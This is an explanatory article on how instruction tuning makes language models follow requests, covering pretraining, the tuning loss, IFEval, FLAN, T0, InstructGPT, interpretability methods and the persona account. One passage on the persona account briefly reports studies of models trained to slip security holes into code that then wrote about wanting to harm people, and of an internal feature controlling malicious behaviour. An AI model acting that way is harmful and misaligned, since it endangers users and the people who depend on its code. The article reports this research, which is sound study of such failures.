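# How language models come to follow instructions, and why the mechanism is still poorly understood

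## From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text. The assistants people use answer questions, draft letters and keep to a word limit when a user sets one. The first step in turning a base model into an assistant is instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses.

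Instruction tuning uses the same objective as pretraining and takes a small fraction of the compute. Yet *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the model gets better at following instructions in general, not just at the tasks in the tuning data. Researchers do not agree on why this happens.

### What a base model does with a request

During pretraining, the network predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so a higher probability means a lower loss. To produce new text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure handles a request the same way as any other text.

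Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early failure of GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences," it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as a reply but a rather good guess at how a document might continue, since such a line could easily appear in a list of similar ones, for instance on a teacher's worksheet. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained such outputs in the same way: "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." *The Turking Test* (2020), an earlier experiment that gave a language model written task instructions, lists "continuing the instructions" among the typical errors. In one of its tasks, the instructions forbade questions with "why" and some with "how", but 49%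 of the outputs contained one.

The failure can occur even when a model has the relevant knowledge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush and then went on to governors, executive orders and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact but differed in what else they wrote, and much of the dispute over instruction tuning concerns how widely that observation applies.

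### Instruction tuning, step by step

The training data consists of pairs of instructions and responses. People write some of them from scratch. For InstructGPT, the tuned successor to GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors, and the resulting demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). More commonly, Jurafsky and Martin note, developers use templates to convert older datasets. For example, a template can take a film review labelled by sentiment, add the question "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?", and use the label as the answer. Language models now also write or rephrase many of the pairs.

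Each pair then goes into a chat template, a fixed layout that separates the instruction from the response. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a template with a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end-of-sequence token. The model learns when to stop by learning to predict that last token. The wording of the markers seems to matter less, since Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced the meaningful labels with arbitrary letters.

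Now the training itself. Write *I* for the tokens of the instruction, $C_1, \dots, C_n$ for the tokens of the response and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The loss on one pair is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(C_j \mid I, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1}).$$

This is the pretraining loss summed over response tokens only. The model receives the instruction as context but is not trained to predict it. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 3.10. Most of that loss comes from the second token, which the model rated as unlikely. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. A response that the base model would already have produced with near certainty therefore leaves the weights almost unchanged.

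Hewitt and colleagues describe the intuition that instruction tuning teaches a model two things. The first is to act on an instruction rather than continue it as a pattern, so that a request for a tiramisu recipe produces the recipe and not a request for a cake recipe. The second is which responses people want for which instructions. Tuning may not have to teach both, since their models followed instructions surprisingly well after training on responses alone.

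Leaving the instruction out of the loss is also a convention. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues included the instruction tokens, omitting only the template markers. They tuned Llama-2-7B and scored it with AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges which of two replies is better. The win rate rose from 4.42% to 9.78% on one set of 13,533 examples, but hardly changed on LIMA, a set of 1,030 examples (33.06% to 32.94%). The change helped most where long instructions came with short answers. Shi and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting, since their models had a higher loss on the training data and a lower one on new data. They recommend the method as guidance for such cases, not as a replacement for the usual loss.

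### The later stages of post-training

Instruction tuning shows a model good responses one at a time, while preference optimisation trains it on comparisons between responses. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, people rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. According to Lambert, preference optimisation mostly affects style and the subtler things people like in an answer, with a smaller gain in ability.

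Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the three, replaces the reward model with a program. The language model writes a response, and the program gives a reward only if the response passes a check, such as whether the final number matches the known answer or the text stays under 200 words.

According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of the open Olmo 3 models went through instruction tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions from other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Other models in the family skip the first two stages and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A difference between a tuned model and its base model therefore need not come from instruction tuning, since the tuned model has usually gone through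 several kinds of training.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the whole InstructGPT training procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. The InstructGPT team suggested that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since so little training can teach only a limited amount. This inference is plausible but not conclusive, because the amount of training does not show what changed in the model.

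### The parts of a transformer

Researchers examine the model's internals to see what changed. Almost all current language models are transformers, and readers need to know only a few of their parts to follow the experiments.

Every token position in the input has its own vector, a long list of numbers. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector starts as an embedding, which represents the token itself, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

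Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, mixes what it takes from them according to those weights and adds the result at the current position. A feed-forward layer (also "MLP", for multilayer perceptron) works on a single position and takes no input from the others. With $z_i$ for the residual stream at position *i*, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

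$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_h(z_1, \dots, z_i), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i).$$

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these scores into the output probabilities, which sum to one.

Since every component adds to the same stream, components in distant layers can work together. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the basic case, in which a head in the second layer reads what a head in the first layer wrote to the stream. Information flows only forwards through the text. If a prompt opens with "Answer in French" and thirty more words follow, attention heads have to carry the choice of French, directly or through positions in between, to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its first word.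 Only that position can draw on the whole prompt, so researchers studying instructions often look there.

### Probes, patching and steering

Take that request for French as the thing to find.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal vectors. For example, a researcher could collect the residual stream at the last token of several hundred prompts, half asking for an answer in French and half in German, and fit a logistic regression. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses this form of probe, which multiplies the vector by learned weights and squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the property is present. If the probe does well on new prompts, the requested language is readable from that vector, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something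 simpler, such as the word "French", so a careful experimenter will add prompts like "Answer in German: who was the French king in 1700?" to rule that out.

Activation patching tests whether a component of a model has a causal effect on its output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure with three passes through the model. For example, the first pass processes "Answer in French: what colour is the sky?" and the researcher stores the activations. The second processes the same prompt with "German" in place of "French". The third repeats the second, but the researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its stored value from the French run. If the most likely first word shifts from "Der" to "Le", that head's output carries at least part of the difference between the two requests and affects the model's prediction. Repeating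 this for every head shows which ones carry the difference. The two prompts should differ as little as possible, as in the patching experiments of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), because the patch also carries over any other differences between them.

A patching result applies only to the prompts and measure used to obtain it. It shows that an activation affects the output, but not what the activation represents. A head may still matter even if patching it has no effect, because another head can carry the same information.

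A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream while the model runs. To find one for French, the researcher usually averages the activations over prompts that ask for French, averages them over the same prompts without that request, and subtracts the second average from the first to get *v*. The researcher then asks the model "What colour is the sky?", without asking for French, and adds $\alpha v$ at some layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model answers in French, the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model may use a different mechanism when a user asks for French in words. The vector may also contain more than the language, such as a more formal tone. A large $\alpha$ can push the activations far from anything that ordinary text produces, and the output then tends to become incoherent.

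### IFEval: checking instructions by program

Patching and steering experiments depend on judging whether the model followed the instruction, which is often a matter of opinion. Readers may disagree about whether a reply has a "funny tone", human raters are slow and expensive, and a language model acting as judge makes its own errors. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids these problems with IFEval, a benchmark that tests only instructions a short program can check. Its 25 types of instruction include a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a given number of times, an exact number of bullet points, a reply entirely in lower case, a reply without commas and a reply in a particular language.

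The benchmark has 541 prompts. Zhou and colleagues made them by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to ordinary requests. They then used a language model to filter out combinations that made no sense, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and to rephrase the rest so that a model could not score well by recognising one stock phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

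Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints that the replies satisfy, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reply satisfies every constraint. A reply that meets two constraints out of three earns two thirds of the credit on the first measure and none on the second. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% on instruction-level accuracy and 76.89% on prompt-level accuracy. PaLM 2 S, a small model from Google, scored 55.76% and 43.07%.

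Those scores are strict, and strict checking can be unfair. If a model has to end an email with a set phrase, it may print the phrase in bold, and the added asterisks break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compute a loose score. The program tries eight versions of each reply, with and without the asterisks, first line and last line, and accepts the reply if any version passes. Loose checking can wrongly accept a reply, since one that runs over its word limit can pass once its first line is removed. The choice made little difference for GPT-4, whose loose prompt-level score was 79.30%.

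IFEval scores replies objectively, but only by taking a narrow view of what following an instruction means. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a reply that named the wrong person and left out the year would pass. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) recounts how later benchmarks, among them FollowBench and IFBench, have widened the range of constraints and combined them in harder ways. Comparing models is also difficult because developers train some of them on constraints that a program can score. In the Tülu 3 recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, the reinforcement-learning data include prompts with IFEval-style constraints. A high score from a model trained this way may owe as much to practice on the format as to any general grasp of instructions.

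## Broad gains from little training

Three projects from 2021 and 2022 tested tuned models on kinds of tasks that the tuning data left out, so practice on a format could not explain a good score. The models are long out of date, but researchers are still trying to explain why a short period of training on some tasks made them better at others.

### Tasks the tuning data left out

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one cluster, they tuned a copy on the others. The copy they tested on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had therefore seen no inference examples during tuning. They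 also excluded paraphrase data from that copy's tuning because the two tasks are similar.

The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets in zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. This count slightly favors FLAN because it uses the template that did best on a separate development set. Tuning also raised the score on most datasets relative to FLAN's own base model, which is a cleaner comparison. Tuning took 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the number in pretraining. At 8,192 tokens a step, that is at most 246 million tokens, compared with 2.49 trillion in the pretraining corpus.

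Tuning helped little on tasks posed as unfinished sentences. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets that test commonsense reasoning or the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues point out that instructions are largely redundant for these tasks, since pretraining already teaches a model to finish sentences.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar test on a smaller model. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, another Google model, on 39 datasets and held out four types of task, including natural language inference. The resulting model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it was about one sixteenth the size. The team encouraged the 36 people who contributed prompts to be inventive. One prompt for spotting paraphrases is written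 as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

In both projects, more varied tuning data gave better results on new tasks. FLAN's average score on three held-out clusters kept rising as Wei and colleagues increased the number of tuning clusters from one to seven, although adding the sentiment analysis cluster made almost no difference. The effect of varied prompt wording differed between the projects. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of the 11 datasets, but extra templates made a negligible difference to FLAN.

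Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks was enough. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation, and another on inputs labeled only with the task and dataset name. Both did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. This is evidence that the instructions matter, but it isn't decisive. The model tuned on bare inputs was first given instructions during the test, so the unfamiliar format may account for some of its deficit.

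The effect of model size is harder to interpret. Instruction tuning improved the performance of Google's 68- and 137-billion-parameter models on held-out tasks but worsened that of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions. T0 makes that explanation doubtful, because a version with only 3 billion parameters improved on new tasks after training on about as many datasets. Webson and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to T5's different pretraining or their own more varied prompts, but did not test which. They "remain agnostic" about why prompts help a model generalise at all.

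### InstructGPT's preferences, languages and code

FLAN and T0 were trained on academic datasets, many of them with short answers that a program can score. InstructGPT was trained on the kind of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, nearly half of which were requests for a piece of writing. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare outputs on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prefix with worked examples. The team chose that prefix after two members had each spent an hour looking for the best one.

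These numbers measure what the contractors liked, not correctness. They also reflect both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Models with instruction tuning alone scored between GPT-3 with its prefix and the finished InstructGPT, so instruction tuning accounts for part of the gain. For the largest model, instruction tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), while reinforcement learning took 60 and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. Instruction tuning therefore used about 0.13% as much compute as pretraining.

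Tuning carries over to new tasks, but it helps a good deal if the training examples resemble those tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on the T0 data, using about a million examples each time. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than one tuned on demonstrations for only 13,000 prompts. Classification and question answering, which academic datasets favour, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

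The evidence on other languages and on code is more striking but much weaker. More than 96% of the tuning data was in English, and little of it was code. One French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt asked what a list was for in a short program. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They also report that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, and that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

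"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concludes that its models can "generalize the notion of 'following instructions'". This mostly restates the result rather than explaining it. OpenAI at least proposes a cause when it suggests that tuning "unlocks" existing abilities.

### Why supervised learning would not predict this

Instruction tuning is supervised learning, and the standard theory of supervised learning promises much less than these results. Let *D* be the distribution that the training pairs come from, with *I* for an instruction and *C* for a response. Training aims to lower the expected loss

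$$R_D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(I,C)\sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(C \mid I)\right].$$

When a model has enough training examples for its flexibility, a low average loss on those examples implies a low loss on new pairs from the same distribution, but not on pairs from a different one. Nobody would expect a spam filter trained on English email to work on Finnish email. FLAN's held-out clusters are different distributions by design.

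Suppose a developer tunes a model on English requests only, with English replies. At least three kinds of model would fit the data equally well:

- one that does what any request asks, in the language of the request;
- one that does what English requests ask and continues all other text as a base model would;
- one that does what any request asks but always replies in English.

The loss is the same for all of them, since they behave identically on every training pair. Which one results must therefore depend on the model's starting weights or on how training adjusts those weights. InstructGPT seems to have ended up somewhere between the first and the third.

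Similar internal representations across languages are probably part of the reason instruction tuning in one language affects behaviour in others. A base model that can translate between French and English presumably represents a French request and its English equivalent in similar ways, so a change in how the model treats one would carry over to the other. This fits the observation in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) that more capable models also get better at learning the generalisations developers want. But confirming this explanation would require evidence that the representations overlap and that tuning acts on the part they share. It also leaves open why InstructGPT could follow a request in another language and still answer in English.

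The InstructGPT case is also less extreme than it sounds, because its training data included some examples in other languages. If the demonstrations had the same share of English as the full dataset, up to about 500 of the 13,000 prompts could have been in other languages. A few hundred examples could have directly taught the model something about following instructions in those languages, given that the whole LIMA set has only about a thousand.

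### How well models follow instructions now

Current assistants seldom answer a request with more requests. When they fail, they usually do the task but break some of its conditions. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested 13 models on 600 queries from an internal benchmark at Yellow.ai, their employer. Each model played one of five roles, such as an IT support agent, under detailed rules, and had to answer from passages supplied with the query. A language model then checked the replies and counted each time one strayed outside the permitted subject, ignored the required format or length, used the wrong tone or skipped a prescribed step.

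GPT-5 had the fewest violations, with 660, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, with 1,330. These totals average 1.1 and 2.2 per query, though one bad reply can contain several. Letting a model reason before answering helped a little, reducing Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations from 1,202 to 1,094.

Getting the facts right turned out to be a poor guide to following the rules. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini both gave correct answers to 86% of the queries, but the first committed 731 violations and the second 1,077. (On paper, a "correct" answer also had to follow every instruction. The violation counts are far too high for the judge to have applied that condition strictly.)

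The exact totals call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and because the benchmark reflects one company's idea of a good support agent. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT got worse when an instruction contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, find the same pattern in later benchmarks, where models handle simple tasks well but struggle with many detailed constraints at once. Results on IFBench suggest that some of the ability to follow constraints depends on which ones a model was trained on.

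A prompt's wording can matter as much as its content. Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten differently phrased prompts for one natural language inference dataset. The phrasing from OpenAI's own evaluation scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of about 53%, close to guessing. Tuning on varied prompts made T0 less sensitive to phrasing on most held-out datasets, but did not eliminate the problem. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, T0's median score was 33.65% with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% without them. These results show that a model able to do a task can still fail because of how the request is worded, so the cause must lie in how the network processes the prompt. The models date from 2020 and 2021, so the results do not show how sensitive current assistants are.

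### Origin, change and execution

Discussions of instruction tuning tend to conflate three questions that require different evidence. Answering one may not answer the others.

To explain where the ability comes from, researchers would have to identify the training data responsible. Webson and colleagues suspect that pretraining includes a lot of direct practice, since many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers. The most convincing test would be to remove such pages from the corpus, pretrain a second model and see whether the same tuning still worked. Pretraining twice is expensive, so researchers more often look for signs of the ability in a base model. If they find it there, tuning did not create it, but they still do not know which pages the model learned it from.

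An account of what tuning changes would describe how a tuned model differs from its base model, whether in the weights, the activations or the output probabilities. If the account is good, making the described change in the base model should produce instruction following, and undoing it in the tuned model should remove it. Wei and colleagues' idea about capacity is a partial account of this kind, since it concerns what tuning adds to small and large models.

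Suppose a prompt opens with "Answer in French". Explaining how the network carries out this request would mean tracing the steps from those words to the first French word of the reply, and identifying where the network stores the request, which components use it and what keeps the reply in French ten sentences later. The explanation should also predict failures, for example that one phrasing will work and another will not, or that patching a particular attention head will switch the reply to German.

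If OpenAI is right that tuning unlocks abilities GPT-3 already had, that would largely settle where the abilities come from, but not how tuning unlocks them. Tuning might strengthen a single signal at the start of the reply, or it might change how every layer handles a request. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) accept earlier evidence that fine-tuning reuses a pretrained model's abilities, yet they write that "very little is known of how models process instructions internally". Rocchetti and Ferrara likewise state that "the underlying mechanism remains poorly understood", and they doubt that there is only one. If they are right, counting words and keeping a formal tone may each need a separate explanation.

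## What pretraining may already supply

If tuning unlocks abilities that a base model already has, the model must have acquired them in pretraining. The contents of the web make this fairly plausible. A question on a forum usually has replies beneath it, a repair manual pairs each fault with the steps that fix it, and a textbook gives the exercise before the solution. To assign the real reply a high probability, a network must in some sense be able to work out what a good reply would be. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls learning a skill in this way indirect acquisition. Keeping track of what a character in a story wants and knows helps a model predict what the character will say next, so the model can learn to do it without being trained for it directly. Knowing how to descale a kettle likewise helps it predict the reply under "How do I descale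 a kettle?"

Newer crawls of the web probably contain conversations with chatbots too. The pages used for the Olmo 3 models come from crawls up to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. The developers sorted these pages by topic, not format, so their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), does not include the share that consists of questions with answers. But they also trained a classifier to rate the pages' quality, using instruction data, forum questions with explanations, and chats with assistants as examples of good text. Pages that scored well appeared more often in the training mix. Developers may therefore be selecting pages that read like answers well before they deliberately add instruction data.

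### Which kind of document is this?

GPT-3 presumably had the knowledge to explain the moon landing to a child, but it continued the request with another request. One explanation is that a base model's prediction averages over the kinds of document the text so far could belong to.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked this idea out for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In their illustration, the prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the likeliest next word. They suppose that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of a short biography: name, nationality, occupation. A model that predicts such documents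 well has to infer the concept from the words it has seen. With *c* for the concept,

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})\, dc.$$

The first factor is how probable each continuation would be if the concept were known, and the second is how probable the concept is given the prompt. Each example in the prompt changes the second factor, while the model's weights stay fixed. If an example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, it halves the wrong concept's probability relative to the right one's. Ten such examples divide that ratio by 1,024.

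Prompts like this are unusual documents, since a biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than is lost through the abrupt transitions between examples. They assume that the model fits the pretraining data perfectly, that the right concept is among those in the data, and that documents come from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each one.

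Requests fit the same scheme if the concept is a type of document *d*:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}) = \sum_d p(\text{answer} \mid d, \text{request})\; p(d \mid \text{request}).$$

Suppose a request can appear in only two types of document. In the first, somebody answers it, and in the second, more requests follow, as on a worksheet. A base model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, so the odds of an answer are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If tuning multiplies those odds by 50, they become 12.5, and the probability of an answer rises to 12.5/13.5, or about 0.93. The model now answers most requests, although its ability to write the answer, $p(\text{answer} \mid d, \text{request})$, has not changed. A prompt laid out as a dialogue with an assistant can shift the odds in the same direction without training.

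This would also explain why tuning on some tasks helps with others. Documents in which people get answers exist in many languages and on every subject, so if tuning raises the weight of the whole type, training on an English request for a recipe also makes the model more likely to answer a French request for a story. Documents in which people answer English requests and ignore French ones are rare, so that pattern starts with very little weight. But this explanation depends on the network having something like one shared weight for answered requests. Tuning could instead raise the odds of an answer only for requests similar to those in the tuning data, and the formula doesn't rule this out.

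Xie and colleagues did not tune any models on instructions, but they cite FLAN and T0 as support, arguing that training on prompt-like text reduces the mismatch between prompts and pretraining documents. In their own experiments, they pretrained small transformers on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language with five concepts. The models did better at the task when the prompt contained more or longer examples. When the pretraining data had only one concept, extra examples made no difference. Learning in context also failed when the data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but in random order, which suggests that the model needs coherent documents of several kinds, not just varied text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from such toy settings to large language models, and covers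 steering as well as prompting.

### A character instead of a document

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written by three employees of Claude's developer, Anthropic, proposes a version of this idea in which the hidden variable is a character. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate the people, fictional characters and machines that appear in its data. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose side of a conversation the model writes. Each training pair acts as evidence about the Assistant, shifting weight toward characters who would have given that response and away from the others.

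The account predicts that narrow training can have broad effects, and Marks and colleagues list several cases. One model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as if it were in the nineteenth century. Other models, trained to slip security holes into code, produced text about wanting to harm people. That effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because writing it on request was not a sign of malice. The same reasoning would suggest that, in instruction tuning, a character who has helpfully answered a thousand varied requests will probably answer the next one too.

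These explanations came after the results, which makes them easier to produce. In the comments under *the persona selection model* on LessWrong, one reader argued that the account could have explained the opposite outcome just as well. The reader's reasoning was that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the account would also have fitted a model that stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the security flaws in the training data looked deliberate. The reader did not accept this, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The bird names seem the fairer test, since hardly anyone uses them today.

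Taken strictly, the idea implies that a tuned model still only predicts text, with different probabilities for who is speaking. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong, though some behaviour fits it. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat layout, it continued with formatting data from a programming notebook instead of a poem, much as a base model might. This suggests that the odds of an answer rise mainly where the layout signals a conversation with the Assistant.

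Another experiment counts against the strict version. In the prompt, a user proposes to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant gets a simple question about dice, and if it lands tails, the Assistant has to help poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the prompt, its base model typically gave the two about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences should not affect how a pure predictor continues the user's report of a coin flip, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. However, Claude's post-training goes well beyond instruction tuning, and the experiment cannot show which stage was responsible. *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary from Anthropic, also raises the possibility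 that longer and more intensive post-training will make assistants less like characters from the pretraining data.

### When the ability appears

Checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training, show more directly what pretraining supplies. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests when a model becomes able to produce facts in response to six kinds of prompt. The model could complete a sentence and fill in a blank by 70,000 training steps, answer an open question by 85,000, and choose from several options by 99,000. It could not answer negated multiple-choice questions until 868,000 steps, and it could judge whether a statement is true only at a later checkpoint, from a third stage of pretraining that extends the length of text the model can handle.

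In this study, the ability to answer a plain question appeared early in pretraining, but the ability to handle other formats did not appear with it. Knowing a fact in one format did not guarantee knowing it in another. Only 49.7% of the facts tested became available as answers to open questions by the step at which the researchers expected them. A single weight on "documents in which requests are met" would not produce this staggered order, so the mixture account would need either many types of document, each with its own weight, or a separate skill for each format.

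*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of two open models on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Strong performance first became reachable after pretraining, which supports the view that most of the ability comes from there. But reaching a pretrained model's best performance typically took an adaptation (a script plus any added data or weights) of megabytes to gigabytes, while the post-trained models needed far less. These sizes are upper limits, because nobody may have found the smallest adaptation. Even so, multiplying one set of odds by 50 should take almost no information, so post-training probably does more than that.

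Changing the pretraining data is a stronger test because it can show cause. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on extra descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly. After post-training, the models given descriptions of good behaviour behaved better, and those given descriptions of bad behaviour behaved worse. The effects of pretraining text can therefore persist through post-training, but the experiment did not test the ability to follow requests.

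Attempts to trace behaviour to particular documents are at an earlier stage. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls whether the model behaves maliciously after narrow training. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This links the behaviour to a kind of text, but it does not show that the model learned the behaviour from those documents. It also does not address whether trivia pages give models practice at answering, as Webson and colleagues suspect.

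### Base models that have already seen instructions

All of this evidence is harder to interpret because many recent base models are trained on instruction data before formal instruction tuning begins. Developers often finish pretraining with a shorter stage on selected text, known as midtraining, and release the result as the base model.

The OLMo 2 family is a well-documented example. Its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lists a midtraining mix called Dolmino among the data for the base models. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the full Dolmino pool contains 17.0 billion tokens of FLAN instruction data, about seventy times the most that Wei and colleagues could have used to tune their model. Each OLMo 2 model trains on samples of 50, 100 or 300 billion tokens from this pool, so how much instruction data it trains on depends on the sample.

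The Olmo 3 developers kept question-and-answer pairs and chats out of the main pretraining stage and used them in midtraining and the long-context stage after it. They explain that there was too little of this data to matter at the scale of pretraining, and that including it would have made their other sources harder to judge because it tends to have an outsized effect on test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that Qwen and MAP-Neo explicitly include instruction data in pretraining, and that the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining datasets to look more like tasks such as question answering.

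Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much such practices might distort comparisons between models. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, from before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these practices. At the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The gap on each test fell to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

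They also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning older models on the practice material. The fine-tuned models beat copies without that training by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead.

Much of the newer models' advantage on multiple-choice tests seems to come from familiarity with the format. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Older and newer models did equally well on this measure, so they apparently had similar knowledge. The newer models moved ahead when the prompt listed the options and the model had to choose one.

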